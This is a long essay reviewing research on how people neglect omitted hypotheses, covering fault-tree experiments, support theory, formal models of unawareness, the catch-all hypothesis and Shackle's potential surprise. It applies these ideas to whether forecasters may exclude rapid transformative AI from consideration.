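In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with six branches for specific kinds of fault and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged on each branch. Another group saw the same tree with three of the specific branches missing. They should have moved the whole share of the missing branches to "all other problems", because a broken starter motor stops a car from starting whether or not the tree lists it, but they moved only part of it.

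The table gives the average answers of people without special training for the full tree and one of the shortened trees. The last two columns are calculated from the full-tree answers.

| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree | If people had moved the missing share to "all other problems" | If people had forgotten the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 26.4% | 43.2% |
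| Starting system | 19.5% | missing | | |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | missing | | |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1% | missing | | |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |

"All other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose to only 14%. The answers are very close to those in the last column, which drops the missing branches and scales up everything else in proportion. When a different set of three branches was missing, people did a little better, putting 22.7% under "all other problems" instead of the correct 61.1%.

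Experienced car mechanics noticed more of what had been left out, but they still raised their estimate for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, passed this result on to CIA analysts, who also have to judge how complete a list of explanations is. Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide for the US National Research Council, concluded that people don't notice how much has been left out of what they are told, and suggested checklists as a partial remedy.

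Later researchers found the same effect and argued about its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes, fit them under one of the remaining branches, or trust the experimenter to have listed everything important. They found that failing to think of the causes was a broad threat to people's estimates, and that uncertainty about where a cause belonged made the estimates worse. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but they still moved too little probability to the last branch.

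Fox and Clemen offer a different explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They think people start by giving every item on a list an equal probability and then don't adjust far enough. People would start at 14% for each branch of a seven-branch tree and 25% for each branch of a four-branch tree. Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the probabilities people gave depended on how a question was divided up. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis had it.

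If Fox and Clemen are right, adding a hypothesis to a list can also do harm. Suppose a forecaster would, on reflection, give rapid transformative AI a 0.1% chance. If they see it listed as one of four scenarios, start at 25% and adjust only halfway towards 0.1%, they will put it at almost 13%. A sceptic could argue that much of the credence other people give to transformative AI arose this way, and that refusing to list the hypothesis guards against this effect.

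The experiment applies more to sceptics' readers than to sceptics themselves. Its participants saw a tree that somebody else had shortened, whereas a sceptic who has excluded a hypothesis knows it is missing and may be able to allow for it. A reader who sees only the sceptic's scenarios is in the same position as the participants, unless the forecast lists what it leaves out.

### Support theory and unpacking

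Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned findings like these into a general theory in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

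People usually judge an event to be more probable when it is described in more detail, which is called the unpacking effect. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. A more detailed description reminds people of cases they had overlooked, or makes the cases it names seem more important.

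People tend to overrate whichever hypothesis they are judging because they usually lump its alternatives together as "anything else". Suppose five films with equal support are up for an award, and people judging one film give the other four only 60% of their proper support. Each film then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.6 × 4), or 29%, and the five probabilities add up to 147%. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) reviews many studies in which probabilities from both experts and laypeople added up to more than 100%. When people compare two specific hypotheses directly, the two probabilities they give usually add up to 100%.

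People also seem to discount the alternatives to a hypothesis more when that hypothesis is stronger. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) gave participants a murder mystery with five suspects. The sum of the probabilities that participants gave the suspects rose further above 100% when they read more incriminating evidence about every suspect. Brenner and Koehler suggest that a strong hypothesis makes people less inclined to examine its rivals one by one. A forecaster with a detailed and convincing picture of AI as an ordinary productivity tool may therefore overlook more possibilities than a forecaster with no favourite hypothesis.

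An advocate of transformative AI can also exploit unpacking, which means splitting an outcome into separate routes or steps. If the advocate lists 100 independent routes to AGI and readers won't go below 1% for any of them, those readers must accept a probability of at least 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that one or more will work. A sceptic can do the reverse by listing 100 independent steps that must all succeed. Readers who won't go above 99% for any step will end up with at most 37%. Comparing rapid transformative AI with one specific alternative, such as growth continuing at its usual rate, would avoid part of this bias.

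### How hypotheses come to mind

People who have to think of the possibilities themselves tend not to search widely. Feduzi and Runde, in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns*, review experiments in which people stopped searching once they had found a plausible hypothesis, failed to come up with alternatives, or produced alternatives that were too similar. For example, a forecaster whose three scenarios are slow, slightly slower and slightly faster AI progress has considered only a narrow range of futures.

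Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman explained in *Where Do Hypotheses Come From?* (2017) how a sensible method could produce these results. They suggested that the mind generates hypotheses by sampling, as some computer programs do. It starts with one hypothesis and thinks of another close to it. It always moves to the new one if that is more probable, but only sometimes if it is less probable. If this went on forever, the mind would visit each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. In practice it stops after a few steps, so it can miss probable hypotheses far from where it began.

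Their account also covers cases in which unpacking lowers estimates. Participants heard that a scene contained, say, a table, and judged the chance that it also contained something beginning with C. Their estimates rose when the question named typical examples, such as a chair, and fell when it named unlikely ones, such as a canoe, although the question still included "anything else beginning with C". An unlikely example starts the search among improbable objects, and a short search doesn't get far from them. Someone whose first idea of transformative AI is a robot uprising from a film might likewise judge transformative AI less probable than would someone who first thinks of automated laboratories.

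Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman argued in *How We Know What Not to Think* (2019) that people consider by default the possibilities that past experience suggests are both likely and good. Someone whose car breaks down on the way to the airport thinks of calling a taxi but not of stealing a car. Phillips and Cushman had earlier found that people in a hurry were more inclined to call immoral or irrational acts impossible than people with time to reflect. These defaults work well for everyday decisions but less well for forecasts, because how good an outcome would be has no bearing on how probable it is, and an event that has never happened has no history of being likely.

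### How a missing hypothesis differs from a missing product

A shopper who overlooks the best shampoo ends up with a worse one, but the oversight doesn't affect the quality of the shampoo they buy. Leaving out a possibility when assigning credences changes the credences in all the others, because they have to add up to 1. The forecaster who gave 0.7 to AI as a modest productivity tool and 0.3 to a stall might have given 0.2 to rapid transformative AI after considering it. If the other two credences had kept their proportions, they would have been 0.56 and 0.24, so both original credences were too high by a quarter.

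If the omitted hypothesis deserved a credence of h, omitting it multiplies the credences in the others by 1 / (1 − h). At Bouchard's original ceiling of 1 in 1,000, this raises them by about a tenth of one percent, too little to notice. The distortion is serious only if the hypothesis deserved a substantial credence, and sceptics deny that it did. They can add that including it might cause a larger error, as in the example where a credence of 0.1% turned into almost 13%. But if the hypothesis deserved 30%, omitting it would be the much larger error. So forecasters can't decide whether to include the hypothesis from the psychology alone, without some idea of how probable it is.

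The order in which people encounter possibilities can do more harm in forecasting than in shopping. Hauser and Wernerfelt cite an analysis of 129 brands in which the second brand to enter a market typically got 71% of the first one's share, and the sixth got 41%. They explain this partly by the consideration set, because a shopper who is already considering some good brands gains less from adding another. A shopper can reasonably stop there, since a product doesn't have to be the best to do its job, but a forecaster who stops at the first few plausible scenarios is treating the order in which they turned up as evidence of how likely they are.

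### Screening for unprecedented events

Rules of thumb for narrowing the possibilities suit everyday shopping. A shopper buys shampoo again and again, quickly finds out whether it was any good and loses little by a mistake. Even so, the rules can go out of date, because people who don't look at a product can't find out that it has improved. In 2008 about half of American consumers rejected General Motors cars without evaluating them, although *Consumer Reports* by then rated the company's Buick highest among American makes.

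Transformative AI would arrive at most once, so a forecaster can't adjust a rule for excluding hypotheses after a few failures. A good overall record also provides little reassurance, because it doesn't reflect how much each error matters. A rule that wrongly discards one hypothesis out of 1,000 is right 99.9% of the time, whether that hypothesis predicted a change in bus fares or a second industrial revolution.

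A rule that excludes anything unprecedented would exclude transformative AI whether or not it was coming, so failing that test is not evidence against the hypothesis. A sceptic may have other evidence, such as how rarely predictions of upheaval come true, but then that evidence, rather than the rule, supports doubting the hypothesis.

Failing to think of something does not make it improbable. Feduzi and Runde imagine a gambler who is playing with a seven-sided die but has never heard of dice with more than six sides. The gambler hasn't considered a 7, but it may come up once in seven throws. They also mention that before September 2001 the North American air defence command had run simulations of airliners hitting the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Most people had never imagined such attacks, but an organisation whose job was to look for such threats had already considered them.

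*Improving Intelligence Analysis* advises intelligence analysts not to drop a reasonable hypothesis early on merely because nothing supports it yet. The main example is deception, since a country that is hiding its plans will try to leave no evidence of them. The same point applies to AI, even if researchers aren't hiding anything. The lack of upheaval at titotal's materials conference counts against transformative AI that spreads gradually through the sciences, but not against AGI from the obscure research that Byrnes has in mind, which wouldn't have shown up there yet.

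## Formal models of unawareness and of possibilities not yet described

Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have been building mathematical models of unawareness since the 1980s. A forecaster who has never heard of the research that Byrnes has in mind is unaware in this sense. A sceptic who excludes rapid transformative AI also works from an incomplete list of hypotheses, so the same models might describe how that list changes. But the sceptic has thought of the missing hypothesis and set it aside, and whether the models fit depends on how much that difference matters.

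### Why a standard state space leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually represent uncertainty with a state space, a list of all the ways the world might be. In each state, a person considers some of the states possible and knows any fact that holds in all of them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything, given some modest assumptions about what unawareness involves.

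A variation on the Sherlock Holmes story about the dog that didn't bark illustrates the problem. A simplified version has two states. In one, a burglar breaks in, the dog barks and Watson knows about the burglar. In the other, there is no burglar and the dog stays silent, but Watson doesn't realise that the silence means anything, so he still considers both states possible. In the silent state, he doesn't know that there is a burglar. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he can't rule out the state in which he does. Several economists took this double ignorance as a sign of unawareness.

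Dekel and colleagues set three conditions for being unaware of an event:

1. The person doesn't know that the event has happened, and doesn't know that they don't know.
2. The person never knows that they are unaware of that particular event.
3. The person is also unaware of the possibility of being unaware of it.

Watson cannot meet all three conditions. He is unaware of the burglar only in the silent state, so in this model "Watson is unaware of the burglar" is the same event as "there is no burglar". By the third condition he must also be unaware of this event, and by the first he must then not know that he doesn't know it. But he never knows it, because when there is no burglar he considers both states possible. "Watson doesn't know it" is therefore true in every state, and standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state. So Watson knows that he doesn't know it,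 which contradicts the first condition.

The same argument works for any event E and any number of states. Let K(E) be the states in which a person knows E, U(E) the states in which they are unaware of it, and Ω the set of all states. Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ not K(not K(U(E))) = not K(Ω) = ∅.

The first step uses the third condition and the second step uses the first. The second condition makes K(U(E)) empty, so "not K(U(E))" is the whole of Ω. Since everyone knows what is true throughout Ω, there is no state in which the person is unaware of E.

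Dekel and colleagues explain the result informally by saying that someone unaware of a possibility can't fully understand the state space, while the standard model assumes full understanding. They trace this to two assumptions. One is that every state in the model is a real possibility, not merely a device for describing how a person sees things. The other is that the set of states in which a fact is true determines whether a person knows it.

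Some later writers think the result proves less than its title suggests. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) attributes the result to the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, and shows that a weaker version of this assumption allows unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard state spaces may fail for only one of them.

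### Awareness lists and layered state spaces

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern avoided the difficulty by giving each person a list of what they are aware of. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont 2020) uses a version in which a person explicitly believes a statement if it is true in every state they consider possible and they are aware of every basic statement it contains. "Either the dog barked or it didn't" is true in every state, but Watson doesn't explicitly believe it if barking isn't on his list. Whether a person knows a fact therefore depends on more than the set of states in which it is true.

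In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2005) used several state spaces, ordered by how much each can express. Suppose there are two questions about the next decade: whether interest rates will rise, and whether machines will take over scientific research. The richest space has four states, one for each combination of answers. Two poorer spaces have two states each and cover one question apiece, and the poorest space has a single state and covers neither. A projection maps each state in a richer space to a state in a poorer one by dropping whatever the poorer one can't express. For example, "rates rise and machines take over research" and "rates rise and they don't" both become "rates rise". Someone who reasons only about interest rates is unaware both that machines might take over research and that they might not.

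This symmetry distinguishes unawareness from zero credence. In an example from Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, someone is buying a firm that may face an expensive lawsuit, and can choose between three contracts:

| Contract | Who pays for a lawsuit | What the buyer owes if there is no lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer | Nothing |
| 2 | The seller | Nothing |
| 3 | The seller | Extra compensation to the seller |

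A buyer who gives the lawsuit zero credence is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but rejects contract 3, because they are sure they would have to pay the compensation. A buyer who is certain of the lawsuit rejects contract 1. Only a buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit is indifferent between all three. Schipper acknowledges that the test has a practical weakness, because reading the small print may make a buyer aware of the lawsuit.

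### Refinement and expansion

*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, uses a trip to the cinema to illustrate two ways awareness can grow. You don't know which film is showing tonight, but you expect it to be in French or German, and to be a thriller or a comedy. Then you remember that your French and German are poor, so it matters whether the dialogue is difficult. Adding this distinction is refinement, because it splits the old possibilities into finer ones. Realising instead that the film could be a drama is expansion, because the old possibilities did not include a drama.

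| Change | Possibilities afterwards | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | French thriller, French comedy, German thriller, German comedy | 4 |
| Refinement by difficulty | An easy and a difficult version of each of the four | 8 |
| Refinement of the French films only | Two versions of each French film; the German films as before | 6 |
| Expansion to dramas | The original four, French drama, German drama | 6 |

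Counting the possibilities isn't enough to tell the two apart, as the last two rows show. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* distinguishes them by whether descriptions get longer. "Difficult French thriller" adds a detail to "French thriller", whereas "French drama" is as short as the descriptions already on the list.

A forecaster might consider only two futures for the next ten years, one in which AI is a modest productivity tool and one in which it stalls. It is refinement if the forecaster then realises that the tool might help mainly with office work or mainly with manual work, and expansion if they realise that machines might take over most research within the decade, since that future fits neither description.

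The wording of the list matters. Another forecaster might have started with "AI transforms the economy within ten years" and "it does not". These two hypotheses cover every case, although the second describes a great many futures only vaguely. Anything this forecaster discovers later, including an obscure new route to AGI, therefore only refines one of them.

### The catch-all

Adding a final item, "something other than everything listed", makes any list of hypotheses complete. Philosophers of science call this item the catch-all, and Steele and Stefánsson name Abner Shimony (1970), John Earman (1992), and Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) among those who have used it. The catch-all lets these philosophers treat a new scientific theory as a refinement of the list, because the theory was already included in the catch-all. When somebody proposes the theory, scientists split the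 catch-all into that theory and whatever remains. In Earman's description, the new theory's initial credence comes out of the catch-all's.

That requires giving the catch-all a credence, and it is hard to say what credence "something nobody has thought of" should get. It is at least as hard to say how probable a piece of evidence would be if the catch-all were true, which philosophers call the catch-all's likelihood. This likelihood is an average over all the theories in the catch-all, weighted by their credences, and nobody has a list of those theories.

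Suppose a forecaster gives credences of 0.6 to the modest tool, 0.3 to the stall and 0.1 to the catch-all. They then learn that machines did half of all laboratory research last year. They judge that this had a probability of 0.05 if AI is a modest tool and 0.01 if it is stalling. If its probability under the catch-all was also 0.01, the forecaster's new credence in the catch-all is

0.1 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.03.

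If its probability under the catch-all was 0.5, the answer is about 0.60. The forecaster has no good way to choose between these figures, or any in between. They can say only that the modest tool is now ten times as probable as the stall, because that ratio doesn't involve the catch-all.

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation and leave the catch-all's credence and likelihood as unknowns in the equations. Scientists can still compare the theories they have. The economist G. L. S. Shackle, who called the catch-all the residual hypothesis, looked for an alternative to probability because of this difficulty.

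Steele and Stefánsson reject the catch-all as a general model of limited awareness. They accept its vagueness, because people often have credences in vague propositions. A cyclist, for example, can judge how likely "some unusual road incident" is without working out whether it would be a collision or a swooping magpie. But Steele and Stefánsson argue that "everything else" makes sense only in relation to the set of everything, which a person with limited awareness cannot access. The catch-all could instead belong to a wiser observer describing the person from outside, but then it would not represent the person's own reasoning, which is what they want to study. A model that gives everyone a catch-all also misdescribes people who don't suspect that anything is missing. Chloé de Canson disagrees and holds that a rational person would always leave some credence for what they have not thought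 of.

A complete catch-all would also make exclusion impossible. Transformative AI is "something other than" a modest tool or a stall, so a forecaster who gives the catch-all 0.1 has set an upper limit of 0.1 on transformative AI, much as someone with an imprecise credence sets an upper limit. A sceptic who wants to exclude the hypothesis must do without a complete catch-all or say that all their credences assume no transformative AI.

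### Expecting to have missed something

People often suspect that they have overlooked a possibility without knowing what it is. Halpern and Piermont represent such possibilities with "shadow propositions", placeholders for facts that a person can't yet describe. They also show how discovering one omission can change a person's other beliefs. Suppose someone thinks they understand a situation completely and concludes that a person behaving strangely is irrational. If they then learn that they had missed something, they become more willing to believe that the person had a good reason, even if what they missed doesn't explain the behaviour.

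The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø built this suspicion into decision theory in 2017 by adding an unknown outcome to the known ones. They proved that a person whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising expected utility, and that the person's choices reveal how good or bad they expect the unknown outcome to be. Piermont proposed that people show the same suspicion when they pay to postpone a choice between plans even though every plan they can think of is already available.

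It is even possible to estimate how likely a surprise is without describing it. In a model that Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, derives from people's preferences, someone who has made T observations, k of which were of a new kind, expects the next one to be new with probability

(αk + θ) / (T + θ),

where α and θ measure how readily the person expects novelty. Suppose that in three of the past ten years the most important advance in AI was of a kind not seen before. If θ is 1 and α is 0, a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, the probability that next year's will be new is 1/11, or about 9%. If α is 0.5, so that past surprises make future ones more likely, it is 2.5/11, or about 23%.

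The formula assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which is doubtful for a field that is speeding up or slowing down. It also gives only the probability that something new will appear, and most new things don't transform the economy. A forecaster could put that probability at 23% and still not know what credence to give transformative AI.

Steele and Stefánsson use a "subjective catch-all" for people who expect their awareness to grow. It stands only for what a person thinks they may have left out and can't specify, so it doesn't require a grasp of every remaining possibility. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker may prefer the plan in every future they can describe and still reject it for fear of side effects that nobody has thought of. In an invented numerical example, the describable futures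 have a probability of 0.9 and an average benefit of 10, and the subjective catch-all has a probability of 0.1 and an average harm of 150. The plan's expected value is then 9 − 15 = −6.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people should expect to have missed something when a situation is new or complicated, or resembles one that surprised them before. They consider radical technological change a prime example. When scientists first sent data between computers the size of small houses in the late 1960s, few people foresaw that almost everyone would one day carry a computer in their pocket. Anyone forecasting AI therefore has reason to allow for surprises, which could as easily be obstacles as breakthroughs.

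### Whether excluding a hypothesis is a kind of unawareness

Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this standard, someone who knows a lot about AI but doesn't think of it when choosing a mortgage is unaware of it at that moment. But most sceptics who exclude rapid transformative AI are aware of it, because they have it in mind when they set it aside and could readily give it a credence of 1% and roughly work out the consequences.

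Some cases are borderline. An economist may be able to discuss transformative AI but need months to add it to a growth model. Because the economist can't take it into account today without much more reflection, they are arguably unaware of it for the purpose of that model.

Sceptics also reason in ways that people unaware of a hypothesis cannot. Watson could learn nothing from the dog's silence, because it hadn't occurred to him that the dog would have barked. titotal had considered the hypothesis that science would be automated, and so could count the lack of upheaval at the materials conference as evidence against it.

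The same answer follows from Schipper's contracts. Suppose an employer offers a pension with a clause under which the employee pays a penalty if there is no transformative AI by 2035. An unaware employee who skims the clause without taking it in is as happy with this pension as with an otherwise identical one without it. A sceptic would refuse the pension at once, like the buyer who gives the lawsuit zero credence.

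Steele and Stefánsson discuss a person choosing a pension who deliberately ignores the chance that a meteorite will wipe out humanity, because it would ruin every pension equally. They don't count this as unawareness, since the saver has judged that the possibility makes no difference to the choice and could consider it again if that judgement changed. A sceptic about transformative AI can't exclude it for the same reason, because it would probably affect some investments much more than others, but the sceptic has also made a judgement.

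Models of unawareness arguably still apply to exclusion, because they describe the possibilities a person is working with, and for some purposes it doesn't matter why a possibility is missing. A forecaster who has excluded transformative AI and one who has never heard of it may publish the same two scenarios with the same credences. If either adds the missing scenario, conditionalisation can't supply its credence. Steele and Stefánsson allow their model to cover a person who suspects that something they deliberately left out should be included. They say this person does, in a sense, expect their awareness to grow, because they expect to learn that what they dismissed is relevant.

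They also mention, but don't develop, the idea that awareness can rationally shrink. Someone who used to believe in homeopathy and learns that it has no physical effect may stop counting it as a possible treatment for an illness. A sceptic could describe dropping transformative AI from consideration in the same way. The former believer, though, can say what they learned that made them drop homeopathy.

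The main argument against treating exclusion as unawareness is that people who exclude a hypothesis can give reasons for doing so. Steele and Stefánsson's theory takes what a person is aware of as given, and rationality concerns what they do with it. That is fair to people who could not have done better. When Iceland built its first hydroelectric plant in 1904, the people who chose it over imported coal did not consider the effect on the climate. Scientists had already described the greenhouse effect, but few others had heard of it, so there would be no point in asking the planners why they ignored it. An official who ignored the climate when choosing a power station today would owe an explanation. A sceptic who has read Bostrom and Russell and excludes transformative AI is in the same position as that official. Modelling the exclusion as unawareness would treat a decision as a limitation,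 and so assume that it needs no defence.

The models are therefore a good guide to how a sceptic's credences change when the list of hypotheses changes, but they can't show that the sceptic was right to shorten the list.

One of Steele and Stefánsson's principles also poses some difficulty for sceptics. They argue that people who expect their awareness to grow should already have the credences that, on average, they expect to have afterwards. Someone who expects to be more confident of rain once they know more about the weather should be more confident of it now. By the same reasoning, a sceptic who thinks they would probably end up at about 5% if they looked into transformative AI properly has little reason not to start at 5%. The principle doesn't apply if the sceptic has no such expectation, or if something besides greater awareness, such as a mind-altering drug, would affect their credence.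 A sceptic who thinks that months of reading AI forecasts would distort their judgement could claim the second exception.

### Unknown versions of a known hypothesis

Everyone in this dispute understands the general hypothesis that AI will transform the economy within a decade or two, but nobody is aware of every version of it. Believers are no more aware of the unknown versions than sceptics are, and both may be equally unaware of the obstacles that would prevent those versions from coming true.

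If a sceptic gives each of five separate routes a 1% chance of being the one that leads to transformative AI, their total is 5% only if they assign zero probability to routes they haven't heard of. Leaving out those routes is similar to the mistake participants in the fault-tree experiment made when they assigned too little probability to "all other problems".

Discovering a new version of a hypothesis can also make the bare hypothesis less probable. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) describes a patient who might have any of three diseases and gives the third a credence of 1/4. His doctor then tells him that new research has split this disease into two variants, and that his tests rule out one of them. His credence in the third disease falls to 1/7, although he had never heard of the variant that was ruled out. A forecaster might likewise learn of a promising approach to AGI and, in the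 same conversation, learn why it failed.

The effect of a new approach to AGI that has not failed depends on which hypotheses a person already considers. Byrnes expects AGI to come from an unfamiliar line of research, so the new approach would refine one of his existing hypotheses, and his overall credence in AGI might hardly change. A sceptic who has excluded every kind of AGI has no such hypothesis to refine. They must either restore the bare hypothesis of AGI or exclude the new approach too, which requires a reason that applies to a method they have only just heard of.

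## Shackle's potential surprise as an alternative to probability

In *Expectation in Economics* (1949), the British economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed that people ask how surprised they would be by an outcome, instead of how probable it is. According to Earl and Littleboy's *Potential Surprise and Choice* (2014), the book made him a star for a time among theorists of choice under uncertainty. His theory might suit a sceptic who doubts that rapid transformative AI is coming but won't put a number on the doubt.

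### Why Shackle rejected probability

Shackle thought probabilities made sense only for events that repeat, such as throws of a die or the claims an insurer pools. He was interested in one-off decisions that changed the world in which people made them. Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, gives the example of a government choosing a new weapons system. Its enemies respond with weapons of their own, so it never faces the same choice again.

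This is a good objection to treating every probability as a frequency, but a person can have a credence in an event that will happen at most once. Savage, a contemporary of Shackle, treated probabilities as credences of this kind. Kwak notes in *A Functional Representation of Potential Surprise Ordering* that Shackle saw no fundamental difference between Savage's probabilities and frequencies, and that he ignored the work that followed.

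Shackle's other objection applies to credences too. They have to add up to 1 over a complete list of possibilities, and he thought that no such list exists for a one-off decision, partly because people's actions create new possibilities. Adding a catch-all, his "residual hypothesis", would complete the list, but it would still be hard to give the catch-all a probability. He called it an "insidious fallacy" to think that this rescues probability. Risk analysts later ran into the same problem. In 1981 Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic who worried only about the scenarios an analyst hadn't thought of. They recommended a catch-all, as Derbyshire recounts in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (2026), but acknowledged that its probability was still an open question.

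### The rules, and an example

To measure potential surprise, a person imagines that an outcome has happened while they still see the world as they do today. If nothing seems to stand in its way, their surprise is zero. If they reject it absolutely, their surprise is at its maximum, say 10. Shackle's main rules are these:

1. Several rival hypotheses, or even all of them, can have zero surprise.
2. In a complete list, at least one hypothesis must have zero surprise, though it may be the residual hypothesis.
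3. The surprise of "A or B" is the smaller of the surprise of A and the surprise of B.
4. A person believes a hypothesis to the degree that they would be surprised if it were false. This equals the smallest surprise they attach to any of its rivals.

The first rule lets people express a kind of ignorance that they can't express with probabilities. Someone might find each of four rival hypotheses as likely to be true as false. Each would then need a probability of 1/2, for a total of 2, but the probabilities of rival hypotheses can't add up to more than 1.

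Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI progress over the next decade will be slow, moderate or rapid. Then a colleague mentions a fourth possibility, that a war will cut off the supply of advanced chips and halt progress for years. The forecaster gives this a credence of 0.2 and scales down the credences of the other three in proportion.

| AI progress | Credence before | Credence after | Surprise before | Surprise after |
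|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid | 0.1 | 0.08 | 7 | 7 |
| Halted by war | not listed | 0.2 | not listed | 3 |

The credence in rapid progress falls by a fifth, although the forecaster has learned nothing about how hard rapid progress would be. Shackle found this absurd. A defender of probability would answer that the four futures exclude one another, so the forecaster is correcting credences that were too high. Both positions are reasonable, because the two scales measure different things. Credence is a share of a fixed total, while potential surprise reflects the obstacles to one outcome.

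Derbyshire presents this independence as a major advantage, but it holds only for surprise, and belief can still change when a hypothesis is added. Suppose a second forecaster gives slow progress a surprise of 0, moderate progress 4 and rapid progress 7. By the fourth rule, they believe to degree 4 that progress will be slow. If they then add the hypothesis that progress will halt, with a surprise of 3, this belief drops to degree 3.

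The residual hypothesis also causes some trouble. If the second forecaster had given "anything else" a surprise of 5, the third rule would not allow them to later separate out a halt with a surprise of 3, and they would have to admit that 5 was too high. They could avoid this by giving the residual zero surprise from the start. But then an unknown alternative would be perfectly possible, so they could not believe in slow progress to any degree, though they could still disbelieve in rapid progress to degree 7. Shackle's rules therefore suit a sceptic who has no idea what the next decade will bring but is fairly sure that it won't bring rapid progress.

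### Levi's serious possibilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi took up Shackle's measure in the 1960s without giving up probability. He thought Shackle had exaggerated the conflict between the two. *Dissonance and Consistency according to Shackle and Shafer* (Levi 1981) argues that they serve different purposes and should not be rivals. *Potential surprise* (Levi 1984) adds that Shackle's ideas deserve philosophers' attention, but that their most interesting use is not the one Shackle intended.

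Levi started from what a person takes for granted, which he called their full beliefs. In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* (Levi 2007), a hypothesis is a serious possibility for someone if their full beliefs do not imply that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of someone who draws marbles from an urn to estimate how many of each colour it contains. They take it for granted that they are seeing the colours correctly, so a demon deceiving them is not a serious possibility.

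People assign credences only to serious possibilities. Spohn explains in *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture* that anything full belief rules out has no probability at all, rather than a probability of zero. Ruling out a hypothesis in this way is very close to excluding it from consideration. Levi also held that people have no doubts about a full belief while they hold it, but can give it up when they have good reason to.

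He described how a hypothesis can come to be ruled out. People want to gain information but avoid mistakes. Let Q(h) be a person's credence in a hypothesis h, M(h) the value of the information they would gain by ruling it out, and q their boldness, between 0 and 1. They should reject h if

Q(h) < q × M(h).

The potential surprise of h is then 1 minus the greatest boldness at which the forecaster would still keep h. In the example, suppose that ruling out any of the three original hypotheses is equally informative, so that M is 1/3 for each. With a credence of 0.1, rapid progress is kept up to a boldness of 0.3, so its surprise is 0.7. Slow and moderate progress both have credences above 1/3, so even the boldest forecaster keeps them, and their surprise is zero. The table shows these values on a scale of 0 to 10.

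A forecaster with a boldness of 0.5 would therefore rule out rapid progress despite an initial credence of 10%, whereas one with a boldness of 0.2 would keep it. Levi had no rule for how bold to be, so this doesn't show that either is right. His method can exclude a hypothesis only after a person has assigned it a credence, so it can't help a sceptic who refuses to assign one. It also gives up the independence that Shackle wanted, because adding the fourth hypothesis, with M at 1/4 for each, slightly lowers the surprise of rapid progress, to 0.68.

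### Spohn's rule for learning

Shackle never found a good rule for revising surprise in light of evidence. He had to modify his first attempt, and Levi judged that the result "remained a shambles". In the 1980s, the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn supplied a better rule with ranking theory, which he developed without building on Shackle's work.

Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, gives each hypothesis a rank, which is a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity. A rank of 0 means that the person doesn't disbelieve the hypothesis, and a higher rank means firmer disbelief. Ranks obey Shackle's rule that "A or B" gets the smaller of the two values. Spohn added conditional ranks. If κ(A) is the rank of A, the rank of B on the supposition that A is true is

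κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

It follows that doubts add up when several things all have to happen. Suppose transformative AI needs ten advances, each with a rank of 2 even if the earlier ones have happened. The rank of all ten is then 20. Shackle considered adding surprises but preferred to take the largest, which would give 2. Spohn's version fits better with the common sceptical view that many separate obstacles are harder to overcome than one.

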